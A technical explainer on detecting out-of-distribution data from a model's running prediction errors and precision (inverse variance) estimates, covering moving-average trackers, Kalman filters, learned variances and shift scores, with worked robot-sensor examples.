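# Out-of-Distribution Detection from Running Prediction-Error and Precision Statistics

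## Prediction errors as a sign of unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether new data come from the same source as a model's training data. It matters because a trained model returns an output for almost any input. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, gives the example of a language model that learned to summarize news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. The model will still produce a summary, and the summary may look fine. A detector is extra software that flags such inputs.

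Many detectors use a classifier's confidence in its labels. Models that predict the next observation provide a different signal, the prediction error, which can be measured when that observation arrives, without anyone labeling the data.

### Sixty-four predictions per step

A warehouse robot might have 64 sensor channels for joint angles, motor currents, vibration and so on. Ten times a second, a model uses the recent readings to predict the next reading on each channel. The *prediction error*, or residual, is the observed value minus the predicted value, so each step yields 64 errors, some positive and some negative.

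The 64 numbers can be raw readings or an internal ("latent") state, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize an image or a text. The arithmetic is the same for both, and many recent systems predict latent states instead of raw readings. *DINO-Explorer* (2026), software for an underwater robot, predicts the latent state of the camera's next view and scores the mismatch.

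Some channels are more predictable than others, so the same error can be routine in one and unusual in another. The *error variance* of a channel is the average squared deviation of its error from the error's mean, and the *precision* is one divided by that variance. (Machine learning also uses "precision" for a different quantity, the share of alarms that are correct.) Suppose that on ordinary days the errors average zero in every channel, with a variance of 0.04 for a motor current and 0.36 for a vibration sensor. Their precisions are 25 and about 2.8. An error of 0.6 is then one standard deviation for the vibration sensor but three for the motor current. Multiplying each squared error by its channel's precision puts the two on a common scale, with a value of 1 for the vibration sensor and 9 for the motor current.

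The robot's logs from its home warehouse make up a *domain*, a body of data with a common source or subject. Data from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID). Data from a different distribution are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and the change between the two is a *distribution shift*.

Researchers also speak of near and far domains, usually loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sense of near OOD as data that resemble the training data "in some way", without specifying which way. If the measure is the average difference in each channel's readings, the same robot with heavier crates is a near domain, and a pumping station wired to the same 64 inputs is a far one. The pumping station might be nearer if the measure is how fast the readings change. The prediction error itself can't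 serve as the measure, because "far domains produce larger errors" would then be true by definition.

### The hypothesis and the detector

The hypothesis is that a model's errors grow on unfamiliar data, so their variance should rise and their precision should fall. Ilin, Valpola and Oja (2004), in *Nonlinear Dynamical Factor Analysis for State Change Detection*, state the underlying assumption for industrial processes, that predictions stay accurate until the character of the process changes and then get worse. For the robot, heavier crates might raise the variance of the motor-current errors from 0.04 to 0.16, lowering their precision from 25 to 6.25.

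Training minimizes errors only on the training data, so errors are likely, but not guaranteed, to be larger on other data. A related measure, reconstruction accuracy, can fall sharply when the domains are very different. *Compression is Routing* (2025) reports on a model that learned to compress and reconstruct program code. The model correctly reconstructed 99.47% of tokens (words or pieces of words) on code, 47.76% on Wikipedia text and 0.57% on random tokens. However, reconstructing an input the model has already received is easier than predicting the next token, and random tokens are an extreme case of unfamiliar text.

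Errors can also grow without their variance rising. Suppose the heavier crates add 0.5 to the motor current's prediction error at every step. The errors are now large, but they vary no more than before, so the variance stays at 0.04 and the precision at 25. A detector that tracks only the variance would miss this change. It must also track the mean error, or measure each error's squared distance from the mean error on familiar data.

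In order, the detector works like this:

1. The model predicts the next 64 numbers.
2. The detector subtracts the prediction from the observation and records the 64 errors.
3. It updates its statistics, typically *running estimates* of each channel's error mean and variance, which move a little at every step.
4. It computes a *shift score*, a single number that is larger for more unfamiliar data. The score may cover one step or a *window* of consecutive steps, and it usually involves a comparison with *reference statistics*: error means and variances from ID data, which then stay fixed.
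5. It compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more shifts. Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item.

A detector can use precision in two easily confused ways, and success with one does not prove that the other works. It can treat a drop in precision as evidence of unfamiliar data, or it can use the reference precision as a fixed weight on new squared errors, as in the comparison of the motor current with the vibration sensor.

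### Fault detection and predictive coding

Engineers have had a version of this detector for decades. A Kalman filter is an algorithm that tracks the hidden state of a system, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, then corrects its estimate of the state using the prediction error, which engineers call the *innovation*. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered statistical tests on innovations alongside rival approaches.

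Such tests work for a linear system because a fault adds directly to the prediction error, or innovation. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) derives this for a filter closely related to the Kalman filter. The innovation during a fault equals the innovation the healthy system would have produced, plus a term proportional to the fault. The test then checks whether the error is larger than noise alone would produce.

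For that, engineers scale the innovation by its expected spread. If *e* is the vector of innovations and *S* its covariance matrix (the variances, plus the correlations between channels), the normalized innovation squared is *e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*. When the channels' errors are uncorrelated, this is the sum of squared errors times precisions. Under the filter's assumptions, the normalized innovation squared follows a chi-square distribution whose average equals the number of measurements, so it should average about 64 for the robot. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025), standard practice is to check single values against chi-square bounds or the long-run average against the expected average. The paper also warns that the check is not valid as it stands if the filter first discards measurements too far from the prediction, as many tracking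 filters do.

*Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) applies a variant to undersea cables. It averages the prediction errors over a sliding window and tests whether the average differs from zero. An outside disturbance pushes the errors in a consistent direction, creating a constant offset that a variance tracker misses.

A Kalman filter computes its prediction-error covariance, *S*, from its equations and assumed noise levels, and for a linear system it can do so before any data arrive. A trained neural network that replaces the filter usually has no such equations, so its error variances have to come from measured errors.

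The other change is that a learned model covers only the states in its training data. Ilin and his coauthors trained a neural model on a simulated, partly chaotic process, then tested it on 10,000 further observations from the same unaltered process. The detector still raised false alarms, many of them when the process entered a region of its state space that the training run had happened to miss. Ilin and colleagues call these alarms "somewhat reasonable" but undesirable, and they eliminated them by using more computation to estimate the state. Strictly speaking, the data behind these alarms were in-distribution, since the same process generated them.

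The term "precision" comes from predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below and receives the errors in return. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) notes that Rao and Ballard's original model had no precisions (inverse variances). A later statistical formulation added them. In it, the network minimizes the sum of squared errors times precisions, plus a term that grows with the variances. Without that term, the network could shrink the sum just by increasing the variances. If the network also learns the variances this way, they settle, on average, at the actual variance of the errors.

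In *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*, Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues weight prediction errors by uncertainty to control learning. They give the example of a late bus. Someone who knows that the buses are erratic learns nothing from another late one, while someone used to punctual buses may conclude that the timetable has changed. Mathematically, the best update to an estimated mean is proportional to the error divided by the variance. Detecting out-of-distribution stimuli is a secondary use, but the paper shows in simulation that error neurons can do it if their response amplifies large errors and damps small ones.

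Evidence from predictive coding needs careful reading because most predictive coding networks don't use precision. Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* that the large majority of those made for machine learning fix every precision at one, which leaves a plain sum of squared errors. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, use such a sum to tell new images from ones the network has memorized, with a capacity close to that of human recognition memory. The result is encouraging for using raw prediction error to spot individual unseen images, but it doesn't test precision or new domains.

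Even a network with adjustable precisions may not have the kind a detector needs. In the simpler version of the network that Baskakovs and colleagues propose, the precisions change regardless of the size of the errors. Errors affect the precisions only through additional units, which the team switched off for its main comparisons of speed and accuracy.

### Unfamiliar, mispredicted or noisy

The robot's prediction errors can jump because the data are unfamiliar, or because the environment is familiar but noisy. The robot can also predict an unfamiliar input correctly, so the size of an error doesn't by itself show whether the input is familiar.

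Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that detecting novelty requires some memory of what came before, while surprise requires only an expectation to compare with what happened. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a kitchen without its fridge, which is novel but not surprising if you already know the fridge is out for repair. Similarly, if the robot is parked with its motors off in an unfamiliar building, it may produce readings that are new but easy to predict because they are constant.

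Xu and colleagues' experiment included the reverse case, in which the images were familiar but the predictions were wrong. Twelve people learned to find their way through a maze of 11 images, with four possible actions at every image except the goal. The researchers defined the novelty of an image as −log *p*, where *p* is roughly the fraction of steps on which it has appeared. By their formula (with natural logarithms), an image seen on five steps out of five scores about 1.0, and one seen on five out of 500 scores about 4.4. Surprise increases as the estimated probability of the next image, given the current image and the action, decreases. Midway through, the researchers swapped the positions of two images without telling anyone. Both images were familiar by then, but calculated surprise rose sharply whenever a participant moved into or out of one of them. A detector that works on whole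 sequences could reasonably classify this as a distribution shift, while one that works on single images would find nothing new.

Predictions can also fail simply because an event is hard to predict. Whenever *DINO-Explorer*'s vehicle turns, the view changes abruptly and the error spikes, even with nothing new in the water, so the software filters out the part of the error that the vehicle's own motion explains. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA2-G, a model that predicts latent summaries of video, on rendered clips of a ball dropping toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped or kept falling. Stopping produced the higher average error in both, so a ball that impossibly passed through a solid platform scored lower on average than one that landed on it. A threshold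 set on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every ordinary landing. The test used raw errors without precision weights and covered impossible events, not new domains. Still, Hristov and colleagues conclude that the error measures prediction difficulty, which has many causes besides unfamiliarity.

Noise causes prediction errors even on familiar data, and no amount of training removes them. The standard illustration is the "noisy TV", a screen of random static that indefinitely attracts a learner driven by prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds one into a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always show the same picture, and the other half show 200 random black-or-white pixels, redrawn on every visit. The best possible prediction for each random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the total error (the square root of the summed squares)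 stays at about 7.07 even for the best predictor, however often it visits those cells.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the standard distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that remains even with infinite data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove. A raw prediction error mixes the two.

Weighting each squared error by its precision corrects for this. Each random pixel has an error variance of 0.25, and so a precision of 4, and its squared error times its precision is always 1. The total for the screen is 200 on every visit, exactly the value expected from the reference statistics, so no alarm goes off. But the correction covers only noise that was present in the reference data. If the static first appears after deployment, the score jumps and sets off an alarm. The alarm is correct because the distribution has changed,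 even though the static contains nothing for the model to learn.

Some designers avoid the ambiguity by measuring unfamiliarity separately. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) measures novelty by how badly a network reconstructs the current image and surprise by the error in predicting the next latent state, then adds the two into one reward for exploration. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) pairs its predictive model with a second network, trained on the same data, that tries to reconstruct each predicted state. Poor reconstruction is a sign that the prediction has moved away from the training data, and it can be measured before the real observation arrives.

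## How error variance and precision are estimated from a stream

A detector needs a precision for each channel but receives only errors, one per channel per step. It can estimate precision by averaging past squared errors, by using a network that forecasts the size of its own errors, or by running a Bayesian filter, which tracks a hidden state and the uncertainty about it. These estimates behave very differently on unfamiliar data, and in some cases a large error leaves the precision unchanged.

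### Averaging past errors

The simplest method stores one number per channel, *v*, and updates it with each new error *e*:

*v*[*t*] = *a* · *v*[*t*−1] + (1 − *a*) · *e*[*t*]²

precision[*t*] = 1 / (*v*[*t*] + a small constant)

The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the old estimate at each step. At *a* = 0.95, the old estimate contributes 95% and the new squared error 5%. This is an exponential moving average, in which a squared error from *k* steps ago has weight (1 − *a*)*a*ᵏ. The warehouse robot needs to store 64 numbers and no past errors.

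If heavier crates raise the variance of the motor-current errors from 0.04 to 0.16, this tracker's estimate *v* climbs toward 0.16. On average, it covers half the distance in about 14 steps at *a* = 0.95 and about 69 steps at *a* = 0.99. It then settles near 0.16 for as long as the crates stay heavy, so the larger errors become the new baseline.

The formula estimates the mean squared error, which equals the variance only when the errors average zero. A constant offset of 0.5 in the motor current's errors leaves their variance at 0.04, but raises *v* to 0.29 and lowers the "precision" from 25 to about 3.4. To estimate the variance itself, the detector keeps a second running average, *m*, of the errors and subtracts *m*² from *v*. The offset then raises the estimated variance only temporarily, while *m* catches up. At *a* = 0.95, the estimate peaks at about 0.10 after 13 or 14 steps, then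 falls back to 0.04. Without the subtraction, the detector catches more shifts but can't distinguish a change in the mean from a change in the spread. Tracking *m* and the variance separately lets it detect both and tell them apart.

The tracker also needs a starting value, which keeps a weight of *a*ᵗ after *t* steps. If *v* starts at zero, its expected value after *t* steps is 1 − *a*ᵗ times the true mean squared error. With *a* = 0.95, that is 40% after ten steps, which makes the precision about 2.5 times its true value. Dividing *v* by 1 − *a*ᵗ removes this bias. A starting value that is too large makes the precision too low. If *v* starts at 0.5, the motor current's precision is about 4.9 after 20 steps and 23 after 100, although the true value is 25 throughout. A detector that treats low precision as a warning would raise a false alarm every time it restarts, unless it ignores the first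 ten seconds or so.

The small constant in the precision formula keeps precision finite when a channel barely varies. If a sensor sticks at one value and the model predicts that value perfectly, *v* shrinks toward zero and its inverse grows without limit. A constant of 0.0001 caps the precision at 10,000. But the constant is in the squared units of the channel, so a value that suits one channel can be too large for another. Suppose a joint angle, measured in radians, has an error variance of 0.00001. Its precision should be 100,000, but the formula gives about 9,100. If the variance then increases tenfold, the reported precision falls only to 5,000, when it should also change tenfold. Rescaling the channels to similar error sizes beforehand avoids this.

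### How noisy the running estimate is

Even on familiar data, *v* never settles completely, because it always leans on the most recent errors. The amount of wandering follows from the weights. When independent values have the same variance, the variance of their weighted average is that variance times the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights are (1 − *a*), (1 − *a*)*a*, (1 − *a*)*a*² and so on, and their squares add up to

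(1 − *a*)² / (1 − *a*²) = (1 − *a*) / (1 + *a*).

For a plain average of *n* values, the squared weights add up to 1/*n*. The moving average is therefore as noisy as a plain average of

*n* = (1 + *a*) / (1 − *a*)

values. This is its effective sample size: 39 for *a* = 0.95 and 199 for *a* = 0.99.

If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, a squared error has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. Dividing by √*n* gives a relative error of about √(2/*n*) for the estimated variance, which is 23% for *a* = 0.95 and 10% for *a* = 0.99. The precision has roughly the same relative error, so at *a* = 0.95 the motor current's precision of 25 will routinely drift between about 20 and 32 even when nothing is wrong. A drop to 22 is therefore unremarkable, unlike a drop to 6.25.

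Real errors are often correlated. A model that underestimates a current at one step will probably underestimate it at the next, and correlated errors carry less information than independent ones. If the errors are Gaussian and their correlation is 0.8 one step apart, 0.64 two steps apart, and so on, the effective sample size at *a* = 0.95 falls from 39 to between 9 and 10, and the relative error doubles to 46%. Occasional very large errors also make the estimate noisier, because squaring magnifies them.

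A larger *a* reduces the noise but slows the response. This trade-off doesn't apply to reference statistics, which come from a long stretch of in-distribution data. With 10,000 independent steps, or about 17 minutes of the robot's log, the relative error of the reference variance is 1.4%. When a detector compares running statistics with reference statistics, nearly all the noise therefore comes from the running statistics.

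### A tracker at work

*Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) uses this kind of tracker in a mixture-of-experts model, a network in which a router weights the outputs of several sub-networks, called experts. The tracker uses *a* = 0.95, a small constant of 0.0001 and a starting variance of 0.5, and it keeps one number per expert instead of one per dimension. It averages each expert's squared error over a batch of 512 examples without subtracting the mean. The router multiplies each expert's score by that expert's precision.

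In one toy experiment, the model has four experts and has to predict the average of half of its 16 inputs. Expert 0 is reliable, with output noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Expert 2 is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At step 500, Wong swapped the two noise levels, and the precisions followed:

| Step | Precision of expert 0 | Precision of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 13.62 | 0.43 |
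| 500 | 5.46 | 0.44 |
| 510 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 520 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| 550 | 0.47 | 3.71 |
| 600 | 0.44 | 10.74 |

Expert 0 lost 60% of its precision almost at once, while expert 2 took about 100 steps to approach its new level. The variances move at the same rate in both directions, and the asymmetry comes from inverting them to get precision. Expert 0's mean squared error jumped from about 0.07 to about 2.3, and 5% of 2.3 is more than the previous estimate. A running precision therefore drops quickly and recovers slowly, which helps a detector raise an alarm promptly but delays clearing it.

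The table also shows that a mean squared error can combine error from different sources. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would alone give a precision of nearly 100. Expert 0 reached only 13.62, so most of its error came from something other than the added noise.

These numbers look less noisy than a robot's would. Wong gives the tracker's adaptation window as 1/(1 − *a*), or 20 steps, which measures how quickly old errors lose weight. The effective sample size of 39 measures how much the tracker averages, and each of those 39 samples is itself an average over 512 examples. If the examples are independent, the estimate uses about 20,000 squared errors and is accurate to about 1%. A tracker that gets one error per step is accurate only to 23%. Wong also reports that *a* = 0.70 shortens the adaptation from about 100 steps to about 20 but makes the estimates noisy.

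After the swap in this experiment, the router that used precision ended with an average loss of 0.0733, against 0.1544 for a router without it. But the tracker was meant to estimate the reliability of experts, and Wong does not test out-of-distribution detection. Expert 0's precision collapsed even though the inputs came from the same distribution throughout. In a separate test with sequences that switched domain halfway through, precision weighting did not help the router at the switch. We can infer little about prediction errors from that test, however, because its tracker recorded how often each expert was the right choice.

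### Letting the network forecast its own errors

A running tracker can update its variance estimate only after errors arrive. A network can instead output a variance along with each prediction. It takes the same recent readings and outputs 64 predicted values and 64 variances, and each precision is again the inverse of the variance. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it computes each variance afresh, without carrying over any statistic from the previous step. This lets the variance depend on the situation. If vibration is always harder to predict on rough floors, the network can learn to output a larger variance whenever the readings indicate a rough floor, before the first large error.

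Training usually relies on the Gaussian likelihood, which balances errors against variances as in predictive coding. For one channel with error *e* and predicted variance *s*, the network minimizes

log *s* + *e*²/*s*

averaged over the training data (leaving out constants). Suppose the squared errors in some situation average 0.04. The average loss is then −2.22 at *s* = 0.04, −1.58 at *s* = 0.16 and −0.61 at *s* = 0.01. The minimum is at the true value, and a variance four times too small costs more than one four times too large.

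Some recent models apply this to latent states. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) computes a latent summary of the visible part of its input and uses it to predict the summary of a hidden or future part. Training usually minimizes the squared error of this prediction. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, points out that this amounts to a Gaussian likelihood with one fixed variance for every dimension, so a standard JEPA has no variance to use as a signal. The paper's variational version instead predicts a distribution, such as a Gaussian with a learned mean and covariance. This version is different from V-JEPA2-G, the video model in the falling-ball test. Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, also have the network output a mean and a covariance for the hidden part, but they train it to reconstruct the original data as well.

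The loss is an average over training examples, so it constrains the variance only for inputs like those. Two networks can output the same variances on every training input, and thus have the same loss, but output completely different variances elsewhere. The extra term in Huang's objective, which keeps the summaries of the hidden part close to a standard distribution, doesn't prevent this because it is also an average over training data.

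Two networks that fit the training data equally well can estimate very different error variances in a new domain. Suppose that in the home warehouse a motor's speed, on some scale, runs from 0 to 1, and the variance of its current errors rises from 0.04 to 0.16 over that range. One network has learned that each unit of speed multiplies the variance by four. Another has learned the same curve up to a speed of 1 and a constant 0.16 beyond it. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the training results cannot distinguish them. In a new domain, the motor runs at a speed of 3, where the first network outputs a variance of 2.56 and the second outputs 0.16. The precision-weighted squared error should average 1 on familiar data. If the squared errors in the new domain average 1.0, the weighted error is 0.39 for the first network and 6.25 for the second. The first network therefore makes the new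 domain look more ordinary than the training data, while the second makes it look highly unusual.

The variance also can't reflect the error at that step, because the network outputs it before the observation arrives. A high variance on unfamiliar data comes from how the network happens to extrapolate, not from a prediction that has just failed. A detector can still compare the predicted variance with the error that follows, but a predicted variance that is too large will make large errors look normal.

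Learned uncertainty can be useful on familiar data. Gögl and Yau tested classifiers on only part of the test data (selective evaluation), and accuracy usually rose. On the Adult dataset of census records, one classifier's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.1% at the most selective setting. On the Covertype forest data, however, another classifier's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.9%. Sorting easy examples from hard ones within a dataset is a different task from recognizing a new domain.

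The link between learned uncertainty and actual error can be weak. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, trained a model to predict the latent summaries of hidden image patches. The model doesn't output a variance for the patches, so they measured the variance across 50 predictions, each made with a new random draw of a latent variable. With patches hidden in the same way as in training, the rank correlation between this variance and the actual error was 0.33 across all patches (1 would be perfect agreement). Within single images, the correlation averaged 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them.

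The variances were also too small for the errors, possibly because they leave out the fixed noise term in the model's likelihood. Multiplying them all by a single factor reduced a measure of miscalibration from 0.18 to 0.07. This rescaling corrects the size of the variances but can't change which patches the model ranks as uncertain. The result shows that uncertainty estimates can look sensible on a map, concentrating on animals and objects rather than backgrounds, and still predict errors poorly. It is not a direct test of a variance output, because this model trains with a fixed variance in its likelihood.

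### Precision in a Kalman filter

A Bayesian filter computes uncertainty at every step, from which a precision can be derived, but in the standard Kalman filter this uncertainty does not depend on how accurate the predictions turn out to be.

The case of one slowly drifting quantity is enough to see why. The filter stores an estimate of the quantity and the variance *P* of that estimate. It also has two fixed, known noise levels: *Q*, the variance of the drift in one step, and *R*, the variance of the measurement noise. Each step goes as follows:

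1. The variance grows because the quantity may have drifted: *P*′ = *P* + *Q*.
2. The filter computes the expected variance of the next prediction error: *S* = *P*′ + *R*.
3. The measurement arrives, and the estimate moves by *K* times the prediction error, where *K* = *P*′/*S*.
4. The variance shrinks because the filter has gained information: *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*′.

The measured value appears only in step 3, where it updates the estimate. Every variance in the other steps depends only on *P*, *Q* and *R*. The same is true of the matrix version with many channels if the system is linear and its matrices and noise levels are known in advance.

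With process noise variance *Q* = 1 and measurement noise variance *R* = 2, a Kalman filter that starts with estimate variance *P* = 10 has variances of 1.69, 1.15 and 1.04 after its first three measurements, whatever those measurements are. *P* settles at 1, with prediction-error variance *S* = 4 and gain *K* = 0.5. A prediction error of 0.5 then moves the estimate by 0.25, and an error of 50 moves it by 25, but *P* is 1 after either one. The precision of the estimate, 1/*P*, is therefore also 1 in both cases, so it can't show that a measurement was surprising.

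The prediction error can still distinguish the two cases. The normalized innovation squared, here the squared error divided by *S*, is about 0.06 for the small error and 625 for the large one, against an expected average of 1. A detector built on a Kalman filter should therefore use the filter's precision to weight new errors, rather than rely on a drop in precision. In filtering, "precision" often refers to 1/*P*, the confidence in the hidden state, whereas the precision of the prediction error is 1/*S*. Neither depends on the measured values here.

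Nonlinear filters are a partial exception. Many of them approximate the system as linear around the current estimate, so earlier measurements affect the variances by changing where that approximation is made. Even so, a large error doesn't necessarily lower the precision.

### Kalman filtering inside a language model

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, built a language-model layer that runs a small Kalman filter in each channel. It treats each token as a noisy measurement of a hidden state. If λ is the precision of that state, the update is

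λ[*t*] = λ[*t*−1] / (*d*² + *q* · λ[*t*−1]) + *k*[*t*]² · *r*[*t*]

where *d* is how much of the state survives a step, *q* is the process noise (the equivalent of *Q*), *k* is how strongly the token reflects the state, and *r* is the precision of the token as a measurement. The content of the token, the equivalent of the measured value, again enters only the update of the mean.

Unlike a textbook filter, the network computes *k* and *r* from the layer's input, so they change from token to token. The precision therefore depends on the data, but not through a comparison of prediction and observation. An unexpected token changes the precision only to the extent that the network has learned to give such tokens a different *k* or *r*. This is the same problem as with the learned variance output, because training does not fix these values for tokens and contexts unlike the training data.

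The formula's second term is never negative, so a new token cannot reduce the precision. Precision falls only when the first term loses more than the token adds. The first term can never exceed 1/*q*, which stops precision from accumulating indefinitely. When Shaj and colleagues set the process noise to zero, the precision grew without bound and the filter became overconfident. Accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points on a task of copying selected tokens and by 12.1 points on a task of compressing a sequence, but memorization and exact recall were essentially unaffected.

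On the copying task, the variance of the state generally declined as the layer read more tokens, but it spiked sharply at the tokens that mattered for the copy. Shaj and colleagues use this pattern to examine how the layer filters information and do not claim that the uncertainty is calibrated. In their stacked models, each layer passes only its mean to the next, so the precision doesn't reach the output as a separate quantity. They name detecting out-of-distribution prompts as a likely use of the uncertainty but leave it to future work.

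### Filters whose precision responds to errors

Errors can lower a filter's precision only if the filter treats some noise level as unknown and infers it. The hierarchical Gaussian filter can do this with a network of units, each with a mean and a precision. A higher unit can influence a lower one in two ways.

In *value coupling*, the higher unit predicts the lower unit's mean. When new information arrives from below, the higher unit's precision rises by an amount that depends on the connection strength and the lower unit's predicted precision. The precisions in Baskakovs and colleagues' simpler network do not depend on the errors, because with piecewise-linear activation functions the update has no other terms. Curved activation functions would add a term that includes the error, but it would also depend on the curvature and the error's sign, so it is not a general measure of surprise.

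In *volatility coupling*, the higher unit instead estimates how much the lower unit's value tends to change from one step to the next. The lower unit's predicted precision is

1 / (1/π + exp(μ + ω))

where π is its precision after the previous step, μ is the volatility unit's estimate and ω is a constant. Squared errors that are larger than expected push μ up, and the precision goes down. Suppose π is 25 and the exponential term is 0.04. The predicted variance is then 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the precision is 12.5. If a run of large errors raises μ by about 1.4, the exponential term quadruples to 0.16 and the precision falls to 5. This is the behavior that a detector based on falling precision needs.

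But such precisions are hard to interpret in a deep network. Baskakovs and colleagues trained networks with and without volatility units to classify points arranged in four spiral arms. In the networks with volatility units, the precisions rose by several orders of magnitude during training and ended highest in the deepest layer. At 16 layers, the network without these units, whose precisions were fixed, was more accurate. Because a unit's precision reflects its layer and training history as well as the data, a detector would have to compare each unit's precision with a reference value for that unit.

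*Online Generalised Predictive Coding* (Bazargani, Urbas and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hidden states, the model parameters, and the precisions of both the state noise and the measurement noise in a single pass over the stream. The states update quickly, and the parameters and precisions slowly. The posterior at each step becomes the prior for the next, so the filter never reprocesses old data and the computation per step stays constant. Like the running tracker, it can lower its precision estimates when errors grow, with a delay that depends on how slowly the precisions update.

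In simulations, this filter tracked the hidden states even when the true process had a fundamentally different form from the model. This adaptability is useful in a filter but can make changes in the data harder to detect. When the data change, the filter can lower its precisions or adjust its parameters until it predicts the new data well. If it adjusts its parameters, the errors that would have revealed the change may shrink before the precision has moved very far.

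## Turning many errors into one shift score

At every step, the robot's detector must reduce 64 errors and 64 precisions to one number that it can compare with a threshold. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined ten models with four formulas for turning errors into a score, using seven datasets from water plants, spacecraft, servers and other machinery. On four of the seven, the choice of formula generally made a bigger difference than the choice of model. At one water treatment plant, the same model's detection score ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.6 out of 1, depending on the formula. Most of these models reconstructed their input instead of predicting the next one, but both kinds produce one error per channel to combine.

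### A worked example with two channels

Suppose two channels have errors that average zero on familiar data, with reference variances of 1 and 4. At a new step, both errors are 2. The squared errors sum to 4 + 4 = 8, against an average of 5 on familiar data. Weighting each squared error by its reference precision, the inverse of the variance, gives a sum of 4/1 + 4/4 = 5, against an average of 2.

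Now suppose a network forecasts the detector's variances and outputs 4 and 4 at this step. The weighted squared error becomes 4/4 + 4/4 = 2, which looks normal. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood still rises, because it also includes the logarithm of each variance.

In the table, *e* is the error, *v* is the reference variance, and *s* is the current variance, which here is the network's output. The averages hold if the errors are independent and Gaussian and the network outputs the correct variances on familiar data.

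| Score | Formula | Average on familiar data | Value at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | sum of *e*² | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted squared error, reference precision | sum of *e*²/*v* | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted squared error, current precision | sum of *e*²/*s* | 2 | 2 |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | sum of (log *s* + *e*²/*s*) | 3.39 | 4.77 |
| Mean precision (a fall is the warning) | average of 1/*s* | 0.625 | 0.25 |
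| Log variance ratio | average of log(*s*/*v*) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Largest deviation | largest *e*/√*v*, ignoring sign | 1.13 | 2 |

### Raw and weighted squared error

The raw score depends mostly on the channels that are hardest to predict. The robot's motor current and vibration sensor have error variances of 0.04 and 0.36. If the motor current's variance quadruples, the expected raw total for the two channels rises 30%, from 0.40 to 0.52, while the expected weighted total rises 150%, from 2 to 5.

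A bigger average rise doesn't guarantee better detection, because the scores on familiar data may also vary more. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an example using a related measure, the variance of a classifier's predicted probabilities. On hospital records, a plain sum of variances was 1.7 times as large for newborns as for the intensive-care patients who served as familiar data. This was the highest ratio among the three main measures compared, but the sum had the lowest AUROC, 0.778. Dividing each variance by twice the mean probability raised the AUROC to 0.815.

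Weighting can also make detection slightly worse. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared 700 normal windows of a pushing task with 5,250 artificially disturbed ones. The plain root-mean-square prediction error had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.972 for an error scaled by its spread. The data were positions in a plane, so the channels probably had errors of similar size, leaving little for weighting to correct. Garg and colleagues had already rescaled every channel to a common range. In their comparison, a formula using each channel's fixed error mean and variance had an average rank of 3.2 out of 4, barely better than the 3.3 for nearly raw errors.

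Neither squared-error score distinguishes an offset from a wider spread. Over many steps, the weighted squared error in a channel averages

(current error variance + current mean error²) / reference variance.

For the motor current, quadrupling the variance gives a score of 4, and an offset of 0.5 gives 7.25. Smaller errors lower the score, so an alarm that responds only to high scores misses them.

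### Scores that use the current variance

If the variances are fixed reference values, the log term in the likelihood is a constant. The likelihood then ranks inputs exactly as the weighted squared error does, so it has the same AUROC. The two rankings can differ only when the variances change with the input.

In that case the likelihood score for an error *e*, log *s* + *e*²/*s*, has a useful minimum of log *e*² + 1, reached at *s* = *e*². A large enough variance output can push the weighted squared error close to zero, but can't push the likelihood score below this minimum. However, the minimum increases slowly with the size of the error. With a reference variance of 1, an error of 20 has a weighted squared error of 400. If the network outputs a variance of 400, the likelihood score for that channel is only about 7, against a normal average of 1.

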